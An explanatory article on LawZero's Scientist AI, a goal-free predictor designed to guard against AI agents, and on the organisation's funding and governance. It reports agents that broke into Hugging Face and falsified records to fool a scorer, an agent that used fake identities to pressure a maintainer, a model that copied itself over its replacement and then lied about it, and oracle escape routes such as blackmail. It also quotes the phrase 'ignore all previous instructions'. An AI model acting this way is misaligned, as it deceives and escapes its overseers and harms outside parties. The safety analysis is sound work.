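# LawZero's Scientist AI: a predictor meant to monitor and block deceptive AI agents

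## Why might an AI agent deceive the people who use it?

Scientist AI is a system that LawZero is developing as a check on other AI systems. LawZero is a nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched in Montreal in June 2025. Scientist AI's designers want it to predict honestly what is true, to have no goals of its own, and to block actions by AI agents that it estimates are too likely to cause harm. AI agents are systems that plan and act towards a goal over many steps with little human intervention, for instance by running code or sending messages. In July 2026, agents under test at OpenAI broke into another company's servers and falsified records of their own work, and an agent under test at a British government institute created false identities to put pressure on a real person. The testers had not asked for any of this. LawZero bases its design on an explanation of such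 behaviour that starts with how developers train the models inside agents.

### From continuing text to completing tasks

A current AI agent is built around a large language model, a neural network that developers train in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the network receives a stretch of human writing and produces probabilities for what comes next. The training software then adjusts the network slightly to make the real continuation more probable. Repeating this over a large fraction of everything ever digitized gives the model encyclopedic knowledge and makes it good at imitating whoever is likely to be writing, whether or not that person is honest.

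The second stage is reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. The model attempts a task many times, a person or a program scores the attempts, and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), Bengio distinguished three uses of it. Developers reward the model for reasoning its way to answers that a program can check. They also reward it for completing tasks with software tools or in dealings with people. In what they call alignment training, they reward it for behaviour that human raters approve of, or that another AI system predicts those raters would approve of.

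To make an agent, engineers connect the trained model to tools. A surrounding program carries out the commands in the model's text, so if the model writes a command to delete a file, the program deletes it. The program then feeds the results back to the model and prompts it for the next step, until the task is finished or the budget runs out.

Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, objects that talk of rogue agents is an anthropomorphism that obscures important issues. Bengio uses words such as "goal" and "try" as shorthand for a mechanism in which, after enough trial and error, a system acts as though it were pursuing the things that used to earn it reward. Describing the system this way helps predict what it will do. His argument does not require the system to have experiences or human-like intent.

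### Two sources of goals that nobody specified

Researchers call an AI system misaligned when it steers towards outcomes that differ from what its developers and users intend. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) trace misalignment to "implicit agency", which is goal-directed behaviour that the designers never specified and may be unable to detect in what the system says. They think implicit agency arises from imitation and from reward.

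One argument is that an AI agent may learn to deceive by imitating human writing. People write in pursuit of goals, and much of what they write concerns survival, status and control over their own circumstances. A network that learns to continue such text may also learn to reproduce the drives behind it, including the readiness to lie to satisfy them. Bengio and colleagues say only that this happens "plausibly", and their caution is fair because a model can describe a liar convincingly without lying to its user.

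Reward gives a more direct reason for deception. Raters can score only what they see, so training favours whatever wins their approval, and a pleasing false answer may score higher than an unwelcome true one. The familiar result is sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and confirm what they already believe, which training can produce even if nobody intends it.

A model rewarded for finishing tasks faces a similar incentive. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyses agents that earn reward for completing a mission and lose some when an imperfect monitor catches them breaking a safety rule. As an invented example, suppose completion earns 10 points, a detected violation loses 20, and the monitor detects one violation in five. On a hard task, an agent that follows the rules succeeds one time in ten and averages 1 point. An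 agent that breaks them always succeeds and averages 6 points, which is 10 minus an average penalty of 4. Training will favour the violation unless the monitor catches more than 45% of cases, and if the agent also gets better at avoiding detection, more training makes the problem worse. Baum argues that adding alignment training may not be enough, because a model that can distinguish it from task training can learn to follow the rules only during alignment training.

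Better-written goals would only partly help. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) compares the difficulty of writing them to that of drafting a law without loopholes, since people who want to satisfy the letter of the law but not its spirit will work hard to find one. Even a perfectly stated goal can go wrong if the model learns a slightly different goal that produces the same behaviour during training, because the difference shows only once people are using the model.

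### Why many goals would favour self-preservation

A model might resist being switched off because it has picked up the drive to survive from human writing. Bengio and his co-authors also rely on an older theoretical argument that does not depend on imitation. It concerns instrumental goals, which are worth pursuing because they help achieve other goals. An agent cannot sort invoices, design a drug or play chess after it has been shut down. Staying in operation, learning about the world and gaining control over it help with almost any goal, so a sufficiently capable planner would tend to pursue them. Deception follows if the planner also predicts that people would stop it once they knew what it was doing.

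The argument concerns idealized planners that are good at finding the best course of action. How far it applies to the models that companies train is disputed, and for some time the evidence came from staged experiments. In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, a talk to other researchers, Bengio described an early experiment in which a model found in its files that a new version would replace it, copied itself over the new version, and then claimed not to know what had happened when asked. A 2025 experiment placed models in a simulated workplace where they faced replacement, and some took harmful actions such as blackmail. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), which lists these and similar results, adds that the literature lacks a theory of when and why the behaviour occurs. A sceptic could reply that the experimenters had written scenarios in which scheming was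 the obvious continuation.

### The incidents of July 2026

That reply is harder to make about the events at OpenAI. The company was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks in which an agent must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a secret string. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed among themselves were among those 198. The agents ran in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) with lighter safeguards than OpenAI applies to its public products.

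METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study dangerous behaviour in AI systems, sent three people to investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, communicated through an improvised message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and gained access to its internal systems. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release accounted for about 95% of the activity, and the public model GPT-5.6 Sol for the rest. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, about a week after the break-in.

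The agents already had a way to produce the secret strings by cheating, but they believed that an automatic scorer would read the record of their work and reject answers obtained in the wrong way. Most of those that joined the attack hoped to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contained falsified records of the agent's own commands, though as far as the investigators could see, these were all small tests. In fact, OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how answers were obtained, and the effort did not improve the agents' scores.

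Many agents recognized in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few declined to take part. Wijk and colleagues found no agent that tried to alert a human, and only rare, weak signs that agents intended to deceive humans rather than automatic checks. The incident is strong evidence of cheating and concealment, but weaker evidence that the agents were plotting against people.

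Their findings have limits. The three spent six days on site, unpaid, working on seven questions they had agreed on with OpenAI, which could redact non-public information. The questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. The three also had to delegate much of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, and could not rule out that it had misled them.

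The clearer case of deception aimed at a human comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In late July 2026 it ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and edited its earlier activity to look harmless when someone challenged it. It also created several fake identities to press a volunteer maintainer into approving the code, but the maintainer refused.

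The institute thinks that deception "emerged as a by-product of pursuing the task". It had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some of the developers' filters. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the rules, though agents misbehaved in some runs without that fault. The institute could not determine to what extent the agent thought the scenario was fictional.

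Many other incidents have been reported besides these two cases, but the evidence is uneven. METR has documented dozens across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. Common Dreams covered a study by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which found that reports of "scheming" by chatbots and agents, collected from users on X, rose nearly fivefold in about six months. Users choose what to post, so these reports are not a representative sample, and their number would grow as more agents came into use even if each agent behaved no worse.

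### How well the explanation fits

In the OpenAI case, the reward explanation fits best. The agents worked to satisfy a scorer, many of them on tasks with no honest solution, where cheating has the greatest advantage over honest work. OpenAI also found that complex cheating had become more frequent during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had reinforced it.

Simple self-preservation does not explain the agents' behavior well, because some ended their own runs, or seriously risked failing their own tasks, to gather information for the others. Bengio's account partly explains this, since he treats survival only as a means, and an agent can serve its goal by leaving the work to others that share it. He also argues that cooperation is rational for reward-seeking agents whose goals overlap. But agents also helped one another when their own tasks stood to gain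 nothing. OpenAI has a simpler explanation for how the agents came to communicate. The company says it had trained models to collaborate in some settings, and the habit carried over to settings where it had not allowed collaboration.

Direct measurements are only starting to appear. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduced a way to quantify which training pressures make a trait more common, and noted that qualitative arguments still dominate the subject. Apollo and OpenAI had earlier devised a test for reward-seeking. It teaches a model what its grader likes and what another authority likes, then tracks which it favours as reinforcement learning proceeds. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the test on Olmo 3, an openly documented model, and did not find reward-seeking. This was one course project on one model, but it suggests that reinforcement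 learning does not always produce a reward-seeker.

OpenAI and Bengio disagree about whether current methods can be repaired. OpenAI is rewarding models for stopping safely when a task is impossible, monitoring more of what they do, and isolating its test systems better. Bengio expects the misbehaviour to become more severe as models become more capable, unless developers revisit the principles they use to train their most advanced models.

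### Monitors, guardrails and degrees of belief

Both sides want something to watch the agents. A monitor examines what an agent writes or does and raises an alarm. A guardrail estimates whether a proposed action would cause harm and can block it before it happens. OpenAI had monitors that read models' reasoning, but did not run them on these tests. It later calculated that the current version of these monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. The incident is therefore weak evidence that ordinary monitoring fails.

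Bengio argues for a different kind of monitor with future agents in mind. A monitor much weaker than the agent will eventually miss things, while one that is as capable as the agent and trained in the same way might itself deceive. He compares the second kind to a prison guard who cannot be trusted with the keys. Investigators already faced a mild version of this problem when they had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read its own transcripts. LawZero proposes a predictor that estimates harm without pursuing goals.

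Suppose it rains on 20 days in 100 in a certain town. That 20% is a resident's prior, the belief held before seeing today's evidence. The resident then sees a neighbour leave with an umbrella, which the neighbour carries on 90% of rainy days and 10% of dry ones. In 100 days that makes 18 rainy days with an umbrella and 8 dry ones, so the probability of rain given the umbrella is 18/26, or about 69%. This updated belief is the posterior, and the rule for getting from one to the other is Bayes' rule:

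P(rain | umbrella) = (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) ≈ 0.69

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often things happen. If it rains on about seven in ten of the days to which a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, those forecasts are well calibrated. Calibration alone doesn't make a forecaster useful. Where it rains on one day in five, someone who says 20% every morning is calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. Still, calibration matters a good deal for a guardrail. If a monitor gives each of a thousand actions a 1% chance of harm, about ten should prove harmful. If fifty do, a limit based on those estimates allows far more harm than its designers intended.

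Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest if its answers are calibrated and no preference about the answers' effects has shaped them. An honest predictor can still be wrong if its prior is bad or it has too little data.

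## Who runs LawZero, and who pays for it?

LawZero aims to build an honest predictor of this kind. It started in 2025 as a small nonprofit funded by gifts from foundations and wealthy individuals. In September 2026, the governments of Canada and Germany promised it up to C$300 million, about six times what it had reported raising from donors a year earlier. LawZero has said it is a nonprofit to protect its research from governments as well as markets, so it matters what the two governments can ask for in return.

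### Bengio's change of direction

Bengio helped develop deep learning, the method of training many-layered neural networks that underlies today's AI systems. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, often called the Nobel Prize of computing, and founded Mila, a large academic institute for deep learning in Montreal. For much of his career he took human intelligence as the model for AI, including the ability to act on goals.

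Bengio changed direction in 2023, in the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In *Introducing LawZero*, his statement for the launch, he says he did so because private companies were quickly approaching human-level AI and nobody knew how to make sure that such systems would not harm people. He began to doubt that it was wise to keep building machines that imitate humans, including their biases and capacity for deception, when those machines might surpass humans.

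He compares the situation to driving his family up a newly built mountain road in thick fog, with no guardrails and a steep drop on either side. Companies and countries that fear losing a race have reason to move ahead before they can see the dangers. He therefore wanted a nonprofit that could put safety ahead of "commercial imperatives". In practice, that meant working on AI without goals while most of the industry was building agents.

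The project developed inside Mila. It became a separate nonprofit corporation in May 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026), and Bengio launched it publicly on 3 June. Many of LawZero's researchers have connections to Mila, and Mila's chief executive sits on LawZero's board.

LawZero's name comes from Isaac Asimov's robot stories. Asimov gave his robots three laws and later put a "zeroth" law ahead of them, under which a robot may not harm humanity or, through inaction, allow humanity to come to harm. Bengio's version, which he thinks should come before all other principles in advanced AI, is "the protection of human joy and endeavour".

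### The first donors

LawZero opened with about US$30 million and just over a dozen researchers. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* (2025) named three of its backers: the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI; Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype; and Schmidt Sciences, which former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt founded. Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, also contributed.

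Both numbers date from June 2025, but news items were still repeating them in January 2026, when they were long out of date. Hemmadi (2025), in *Ex-BrainBox AI boss to lead Bengio's non-profit lab*, already counted more than 15 researchers by 19 June 2025, and LawZero's funding had grown by the end of that summer.

The addition came at least partly from the Gates Foundation, which gave LawZero a grant to develop new benchmarks and algorithms. Hemmadi (2025), in *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research*, reported on 25 August that LawZero would not disclose the amount but had raised more than US$35 million in total. The US$5 million difference between this total and the earlier one may not be the size of the grant, because both totals are rounded and other donors may have given money that summer.

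At the launch, Bengio said that LawZero first had to demonstrate the method, so that it could then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to fund training on the scale of the most advanced systems. He thought this scale was necessary because a guardrail has to be at least as smart as the agent it watches. The money promised since then may or may not be enough to train a system of that size.

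### The commitment from Canada and Germany

Government support developed over about seven months. On 14 February 2026, Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, and Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, signed a declaration of intent on AI in Munich. It covered computing infrastructure, research and training, and mentioned work like LawZero's only as a "potential area for future cooperation". The Government of Canada announced no money for LawZero that day.

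Five days later, Solomon said at an event in New Delhi that Ottawa had signed a letter of intent to become a "meaningful backer" of LawZero, Hemmadi (2026) reported in *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand*. LawZero could not yet say how much it was seeking, from Ottawa or in total. *Ottawa plans major investment in LawZero to support AI safety*, The Gentle Light's summary of other news coverage, cites an anonymous source who put the amount under discussion at more than $100 million.

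The sum became public on 16 September 2026 at ALL IN, a large AI conference in Montreal where Germany was the guest country. LawZero announced that the two governments would provide "up to CAD $300 million". The money is meant to pay for a larger international research team and for computing.

Coverage of the announcement does not show how the two governments will divide the cost. Fortin (2026), in *ALL IN 2026*, reported the joint total with no breakdown by country, no payment period and no conditions. If the anonymously sourced figure from February was right and did not change in the negotiations, Canada would pay at least a third, but that is weak evidence for an estimate. The governments promised "up to" C$300 million and, with no published minimum or schedule, could pay much less without breaking that promise.

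Some coverage dropped this qualification. Riehl (2026), in *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, wrote that LawZero had "secured" the full sum. Other discrepancies in the press come from mixing currencies. *How to keep AI in check?* (Be Giant, November 2026) gives the launch funding as $40 million without naming a currency. This is almost certainly the original US$30 million, which was worth about C$41 million in June 2025. The later figure of US$35 million, or about C$48 million, is a running total that includes the launch money, so adding the two would count the launch money twice.

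On these figures, if the two governments pay in full, they will have provided about six of every seven dollars that LawZero has reported raising or been promised. Their actual share may be lower, since donors may have given more after August 2025. The governments committed the money before LawZero had a product to show. Be Giant reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

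### Leadership, staff and computing

Bengio and Sam Ramadori are co-presidents of LawZero. Ramadori, who previously ran BrainBox AI, a company that uses AI to manage buildings, joined as executive director about two weeks after the launch. LawZero hired him to expand the technical team, raise money and set up its governance. Bengio directs the science. Philippe Beaudoin, who co-founded the Quebec company Element AI in 2016, joined later as senior director of research.

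LawZero had about 30 staff by February 2026 and planned to pass 100 within a year. Solomon, describing the fundraising campaign that same month, gave a target of over 200. The two targets are compatible if 200 is the longer-term aim.

LawZero's *Team* page also lists several people whose main jobs are elsewhere, including the founder of METR and the chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute. Both organizations investigated the incidents of July 2026, and their findings support LawZero's warnings. These ties are a reason to read the findings with some care, but hardly to dismiss them, since METR's team reported little intent to deceive humans.

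LawZero plans to use the government money to open an office in Berlin and build up its own computing capacity. Two Canadian data-centre companies, Hypertec and 5C, will be its partners for the Canadian part. Riehl describes this as dedicated, "sovereign" infrastructure, a word governments use for computing when they want to avoid depending on foreign suppliers. Fortin says that only part of the infrastructure will be in Canada, but he does not say where the rest will go.

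LawZero also has support from NVIDIA, the American company that dominates the market for AI chips. LawZero announces this in a headline on its home page, without specifying whether the support is money, hardware or engineering help. The form matters for LawZero's independence, because a discount on chips would make it a favoured customer, whereas a large gift would add a donor whose income depends on the AI industry's growth.

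### What keeps LawZero to its mission?

As a nonprofit, LawZero has no shareholders who can demand a return, which removes one source of pressure to release a system before it is safe. But it still needs money. OpenAI also began as a nonprofit, in 2015, and created a for-profit arm in 2019 to raise capital for its research. Scientist AI would also need a lot of computing power if Bengio is right that a guardrail must match the agents it monitors. LawZero's nonprofit status is therefore only a partial protection against that pressure, and much depends on who controls the organization and what they owe its funders.

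A board formally oversees LawZero, which announced the first members on 15 January 2026. The chair is Maria Eitel, founder of the Nike Foundation. The others are Bengio; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and a former California Supreme Court justice; the historian Yuval Noah Harari; Valérie Pisano, chief executive of Mila; and Sir John Rose, a former chief executive of Rolls-Royce. LawZero also has a Global Advisory Council, whose first member was Stefan Löfven, a former prime minister of Sweden. Jacinda Ardern, a former prime minister of New Zealand, joined in March. Council members are unpaid, according to LawZero's *Rt. Hon. Dame Jacinda Ardern, Former Prime Minister of New Zealand* (2026).

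LawZero's board and council are responsible for keeping it to its mission of developing AI "as a global public good". Most of the directors' careers and reputations do not depend on LawZero, which should make it easier for them to object. But Bengio sits on the board that oversees his own work, and he is the only AI researcher on it. If he told the other directors that a faster or cheaper design was still safe, they would need outside advice to challenge him. Two of the six directors also hold positions at Mila, so their loyalties would be divided in a dispute between Mila and LawZero.

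The board's priorities for 2026 included fundraising and computing strategy, so the people who would have to refuse an unreasonable demand from a funder are also responsible for finding funders. This potential conflict is common among nonprofits, and clear rules can limit the risk. LawZero's two announcements about the board contain no such rules. They leave out who can remove a director, whether a funder can appoint one, and what would happen to the technology if the board wanted to license it to a company.

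Several of the private donors made their fortunes in the industry that LawZero wants to restrain. Bill Gates co-founded Microsoft and Schmidt led Google. Tallinn, whose name appears in two of the funding credits on LawZero's home page, led an early investment round in Anthropic. Be Giant names Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini as examples of the systems that Scientist AI would watch. None of this shows that a donor has influenced the research. Tallinn has funded work on AI risk for many years, and an investor can sincerely worry about products he helped to finance. Still, these ties would put LawZero in an awkward position if its guardrail rated one company's agents much more dangerous than another's.

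Government money eases that problem by making LawZero less dependent on technology fortunes and giving it less reason to sell a product early. But the two governments want things besides safety. Their February declaration was part of an effort to strengthen domestic AI capacity and reduce reliance on foreign technology. When they announced the funding, Solomon said it would help ensure that the next generation of AI was built "safely, responsibly, and on Canadian terms". On the same day Cohere, Canada's largest AI company, announced a merger with the German firm Aleph Alpha. Solomon presented the merger as creating the largest AI company outside the United States and China.

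Bengio has adopted some of this language. In Be Giant's *How leaders of Canadian-made AI are working to dampen fears*, he says that the technology should "leapfrog the frontier models" of other countries and strengthen the hand of "middle powers like Canada and Germany". He also hopes many other countries will benefit, so this need not contradict the idea of a global public good. A guardrail also has to be capable to be useful. But LawZero was founded in response to an AI race, and it now has backers who are interested in doing well in one. They could disagree with its scientists over whether to publish a powerful method or keep it within the country, or over how long to test a system before using it.

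Riehl quotes LawZero as saying that it is a nonprofit to ensure that it is "insulated from market and government pressures". As of December 2026, its home page thanks its "government partners" and claims insulation only from market pressures. The shorter wording may mean nothing, since a home page is brief publicity, but it is easier to defend. Nonprofit status stops investors from taking a share of the profits, but it doesn't protect LawZero from a government that pays in instalments and can withhold the next one.

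Having two governments as funders helps a little, because one might continue if the other withdrew. If both withdrew, private donors could not easily fill the gap. These donors had given LawZero the equivalent of about C$48 million by August 2025, and an organization with 200 employees and its own computing centre would cost much more than the one they funded. The most useful safeguards would be terms in the funding agreements that fix the payment schedule, guarantee that LawZero decides what to publish, and limit the reasons for which either government can stop paying.

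## What is Scientist AI, and how does it differ from a chatbot?

Scientist AI is a system, still being built, that is designed to estimate how likely statements are to be true. Its core is the Predictor, a neural network that takes in a statement and returns a probability. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the statement is "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and the output is 0.05. A query can also include background information x, so the general form for a statement y is "how likely is y, given x?"

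A chatbot's language model also assigns probabilities, but to the next word. After "It will rain in Montreal on", the word "Monday" may get a high probability simply because people often write sentences like that. A familiar false statement can therefore get a higher probability than a clumsily worded true one, and two wordings of the same fact usually get different probabilities.

A chatbot asked for the chance of rain might reply "5%", but it produces that figure the way it produces any other text, and its training may have rewarded pleasing answers over accurate ones. Telling it to make only true statements does not solve the problem, because a model that imitates human writing also learns from people who promised to tell the truth and then lied or made mistakes. Bengio and colleagues made this point in February 2025, in the paper that set out the Scientist AI proposal.

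Probabilities of statements are also easier to reason with. If an argument has three steps, and each has a 90% chance of being true given the steps before it, there is about a 73% chance that all three are true. Multiplying the probabilities of the words in the argument gives only the chance that somebody would phrase it that way.

The Predictor accepts only statements that are either true or false, such as "Yoshua said 'Hello!'" rather than "Hello!" alone. LawZero plans to rewrite the training data into such statements, each marked as an established fact or as something somebody said. In the July 2026 safety case, Bengio and colleagues argue that this format loses none of the knowledge in a language model, because one could still ask how likely a given word is to come next in a text. They have not tested whether a trained Predictor would keep the ability to answer such questions.

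The Predictor also keeps no record of earlier queries, whereas a chatbot's reply depends on the conversation so far. Having no record makes it harder for the Predictor to carry out a deception that requires remembering its earlier answers.

### The actor and the psychologist

Bengio compares today's AI to an actor who has learned to imitate or please people, including sociopaths. He wants Scientist AI to be more like a psychologist, who "can study a sociopath without acting like one". A guardrail has to understand deception to recognise it, so the system needs to learn about bad behaviour. It should treat what people say as evidence about them and look for the best explanation of why they said it.

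The comparison has a weakness, because a psychologist who understands manipulation is well placed to manipulate. In an online discussion of the February 2025 paper, Raymond D worried that a model trained to predict deceptive agents might extend the pattern to itself. Whether a psychologist is safe depends on whether they want anything from the patient, and Bengio's argument similarly depends on training a Predictor that has no goals.

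LawZero qualifies the name "Scientist AI" for a similar reason. Real scientists have biases and allegiances, and an exact copy of one might flatter or manipulate people, so LawZero describes the Predictor as closer to a network of theories that people can query.

### Three pillars of agency

Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical account that LawZero published in March, try to say more exactly what the system should lack. They break agency down into three "pillars", which the February 2025 paper had already used:

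- Affordances are the actions available to a system. A weighing scale can only display a weight, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code.
- Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer some outcomes to others and to favour behaviour that brings them about. A chess engine has it because it prefers winning to losing.
- Intelligence is the ability to learn, remember and reason, and to do so efficiently.

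Each is a matter of degree. Fornasiere and colleagues illustrate goal-directedness with a classifier, a program that sorts things into categories. They say it has no preference among the categories if its training rewards it only for giving high probability to the right one, but it does have a preference if its designers count errors on one category double. A language model that has only learned to predict human text also has no goals in this sense, but it can acquire them from reinforcement learning, or from a program that repeatedly prompts it to write what somebody with a certain goal would do next.

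Even a very intelligent system with strong goals could not affect the world without affordances, and a system without goals would have no reason to use vast affordances in any particular direction. So Fornasiere and colleagues propose limiting affordances and goal-directedness while letting intelligence grow. They expect that removing any one of intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness would substantially reduce the danger. The February 2025 paper made the stronger claim that a system needs all three to pose the dangers it described, but it still proposed limiting two, for redundancy.

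Allowing the Predictor only to return numbers limits its effects less than it seems to, because people and programs act on those numbers. A guardrail's estimates would determine which of an agent's actions go ahead, and if companies used it to monitor millions of agents, a small bias in those estimates could have large effects. Most of the safety therefore has to come from the Predictor having no goals.

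*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a critical post, accepts the three pillars as a good way to characterize risky systems but objects that "enough intelligence can lead to the other two trivially". This is plausible for affordances, since a clever enough system might influence the people who read its answers, but less obvious for goals. A system can know how to win at chess without preferring to win, and the preference would need another source, most likely training.

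### One query through the four parts

In the current design, the Predictor works with an Explainer, a Scaffold and a Guardrail. LawZero illustrates their purpose with a dangerous query, a statement that carrying out steps X, Y and Z will yield at least five grams of a deadly toxin.

The query first reaches the Scaffold, which is ordinary code that engineers can read. The Scaffold passes the statement to the Predictor, which in LawZero's example assigns it a 55% probability of being true.

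The Predictor can produce this figure immediately, much as a person makes a quick guess, or it can get help from the Explainer. The Explainer is a second trained model, which proposes unobserved statements that bear on the query. Suppose it proposes "the ingredient used in step Y is pure enough". The Predictor might give this a 50% chance of being true, and give the recipe a 90% chance of working if the ingredient is pure and 20% if it is not. Weighting the two cases gives the answer:

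0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55

(The ingredient and its numbers are invented for illustration.) A real query would involve several sets of such statements, and the system would average over them. It could also show the user the statements to explain its answer.

Before deciding whether to release the 55%, the Scaffold uses the Predictor as a Guardrail. The Predictor estimates how likely it is that telling the user "55%" would cause one of the harms the designers listed, and how likely that harm would be if the system gave no answer. In LawZero's example, the chance of harm after an answer is 30%. That is far too high for a deadly toxin, so the Scaffold returns a symbol that means "no prediction".

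The Guardrail is the same Predictor, used to estimate harm. To monitor an AI agent, the Scaffold would have the Predictor estimate the harm from the agent's proposed action instead of from a proposed answer, and would block the action if the estimate was too high.

A chatbot might also refuse the toxin question, but users have found many ways to talk chatbots out of refusing. LawZero expects these tricks to work less well on Scientist AI. If a query contains the words "ignore all previous instructions", the Predictor should treat them only as evidence that somebody wrote them, because it was not trained to follow instructions. LawZero admits that this needs more study, and the guarantees in the July 2026 safety case do not cover hostile queries.

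For a public version, Fornasiere and colleagues suggest letting users ask only what is true, not what somebody would say, and barring questions about the behaviour of agents. The second restriction is meant to stop people from asking, for instance, what an expert chemist in their position would do to make LSD. A version that monitors AI agents could hardly work under that restriction, because it would need to predict what agents will do.

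### How the design has changed

The February 2025 paper instead proposed dividing the work between a world model, which would generate theories about the causes of the observed data, and an inference machine, which would use those theories to answer questions. The world model would give more weight to theories that explained the data well and could be stated briefly. The inference machine would average over the theories instead of picking one. If two equally good theories put the chance that an action is harmful at 80% and 0%, it would answer 40%, whereas a system that had picked the wrong theory might report no danger.

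Bengio and colleagues hoped that this division would let the system train on less real data. They compared it to the board game Go, whose rules fit on a page. Playing Go well takes a large neural network, but that network can learn from games that a computer generates using the rules. Similarly, a world model that had learned how things work could generate practice questions for the inference machine.

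They also planned to adapt an existing language model into a guardrail in the short term, in case dangerous agents arrived early. In the long term, they would train Scientist AI from scratch so that it would not inherit habits from imitation and reinforcement learning. The July 2026 paper keeps this long-term aim, but says experiments starting from an existing language model could still provide useful evidence.

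By March 2026 the two parts had become a generator, which proposes hypotheses and arguments, and an estimator, which judges how likely they are. The estimator now holds most of the knowledge of how the world works, and the generator extracts pieces of it as explicit claims about cause and effect. The current names, Explainer and Predictor, correspond closely to these two parts. The July paper also formally defined the Scaffold and the Guardrail, although the idea of using the system as a guardrail goes back to the first version.

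The new names came with a change in which parts people have to trust. In the 2025 design, the world model had to weigh its own theories properly, so an error in either part could make the answer wrong. Fornasiere and colleagues require only the estimator to be neutral. The generator may sometimes produce misleading or even self-serving arguments, as long as the estimator evaluates them fairly. They compare this to the separation between a government's executive and its courts.

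An untrustworthy Explainer could still mislead by leaving out important considerations. This would not matter if the Predictor's probabilities were perfectly consistent with one another, because averaging over whether any statement is true or false would give the same answer. A real network will be only roughly consistent, so the Explainer's choices would have some influence on the answer.

Relying on one neutral part makes the system easier to study, but the Guardrail offers little protection against a biased Predictor because it is the Predictor. The main independent check would be the Explainer's written reasoning, which Fornasiere and colleagues expect to make hidden goals easier to discover.

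### The older idea of an oracle

Like many earlier proposals, Scientist AI is a kind of "oracle" AI, which *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) defines as a system that only answers questions. Oracles are attractive because they can influence the world only through the people who use them. Those people could ask an oracle about hard technical problems, including how to build safe agents, without letting it act.

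Early researchers mostly assumed that the oracle might already have goals that conflict with its users', and studied how to contain it. In *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017) listed ways an oracle might get out, including blackmail, bribery and answers that subtly change the world until somebody releases it. They also mentioned informal experiments in which a person playing the oracle persuaded another person to let it out surprisingly often.

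One proposed solution was to reward the oracle only when nobody reads its answer, so that manipulating readers would bring it no reward. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020) suggested testing ideas like this with chess programs that advise human players, where some of the programs might be giving bad advice. It concluded that oracles looked "only moderately promising" and would probably work for a short time at best. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) was similarly cautious, saying that confinement might fail against a highly intelligent system but could still be useful for more limited ones.

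LawZero's main addition is to move the safety effort from containment to training. Bengio and colleagues describe training the AI "within the box" so that it is very unlikely to develop preferences. The training would never favour a Predictor because of the effects of its answers. If this works, the box no longer has to contain an AI that would benefit from escaping.

Older doubts about oracles still apply. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as a prominent example of an oracle and repeats Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom's 2012 point that isolation offers little protection if the system is misaligned. That is a good reason to concentrate on training, but it also means that LawZero cannot rely much on isolation if the training fails. The paper also notes that an oracle's advice can change the events it is about, which is a problem even if the oracle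 is honest.

LawZero also restricts answers to probabilities, because an oracle that writes an essay on how to cure cancer has far more opportunity to manipulate its reader than one that returns 0.05. Showing people the Explainer's statements brings back some of that opportunity, since the statements are text and the Explainer does not have to be neutral. The Guardrail would need to check the explanations as well as the probabilities.

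### Is "non-agentic" just a description?

Raymond D objects that the line between agents and non-agents is much less sharp than the February 2025 paper suggests. The paper contrasts a chess engine, which has a goal, with a classifier, which does not. But one could train a classifier to rate chess moves by their quality, then turn it into a chess player just by calling its outputs "moves" instead of "classifications". Nothing inside the model would change, so Raymond D concludes that we learn little about a system from being able to describe it as non-agentic.

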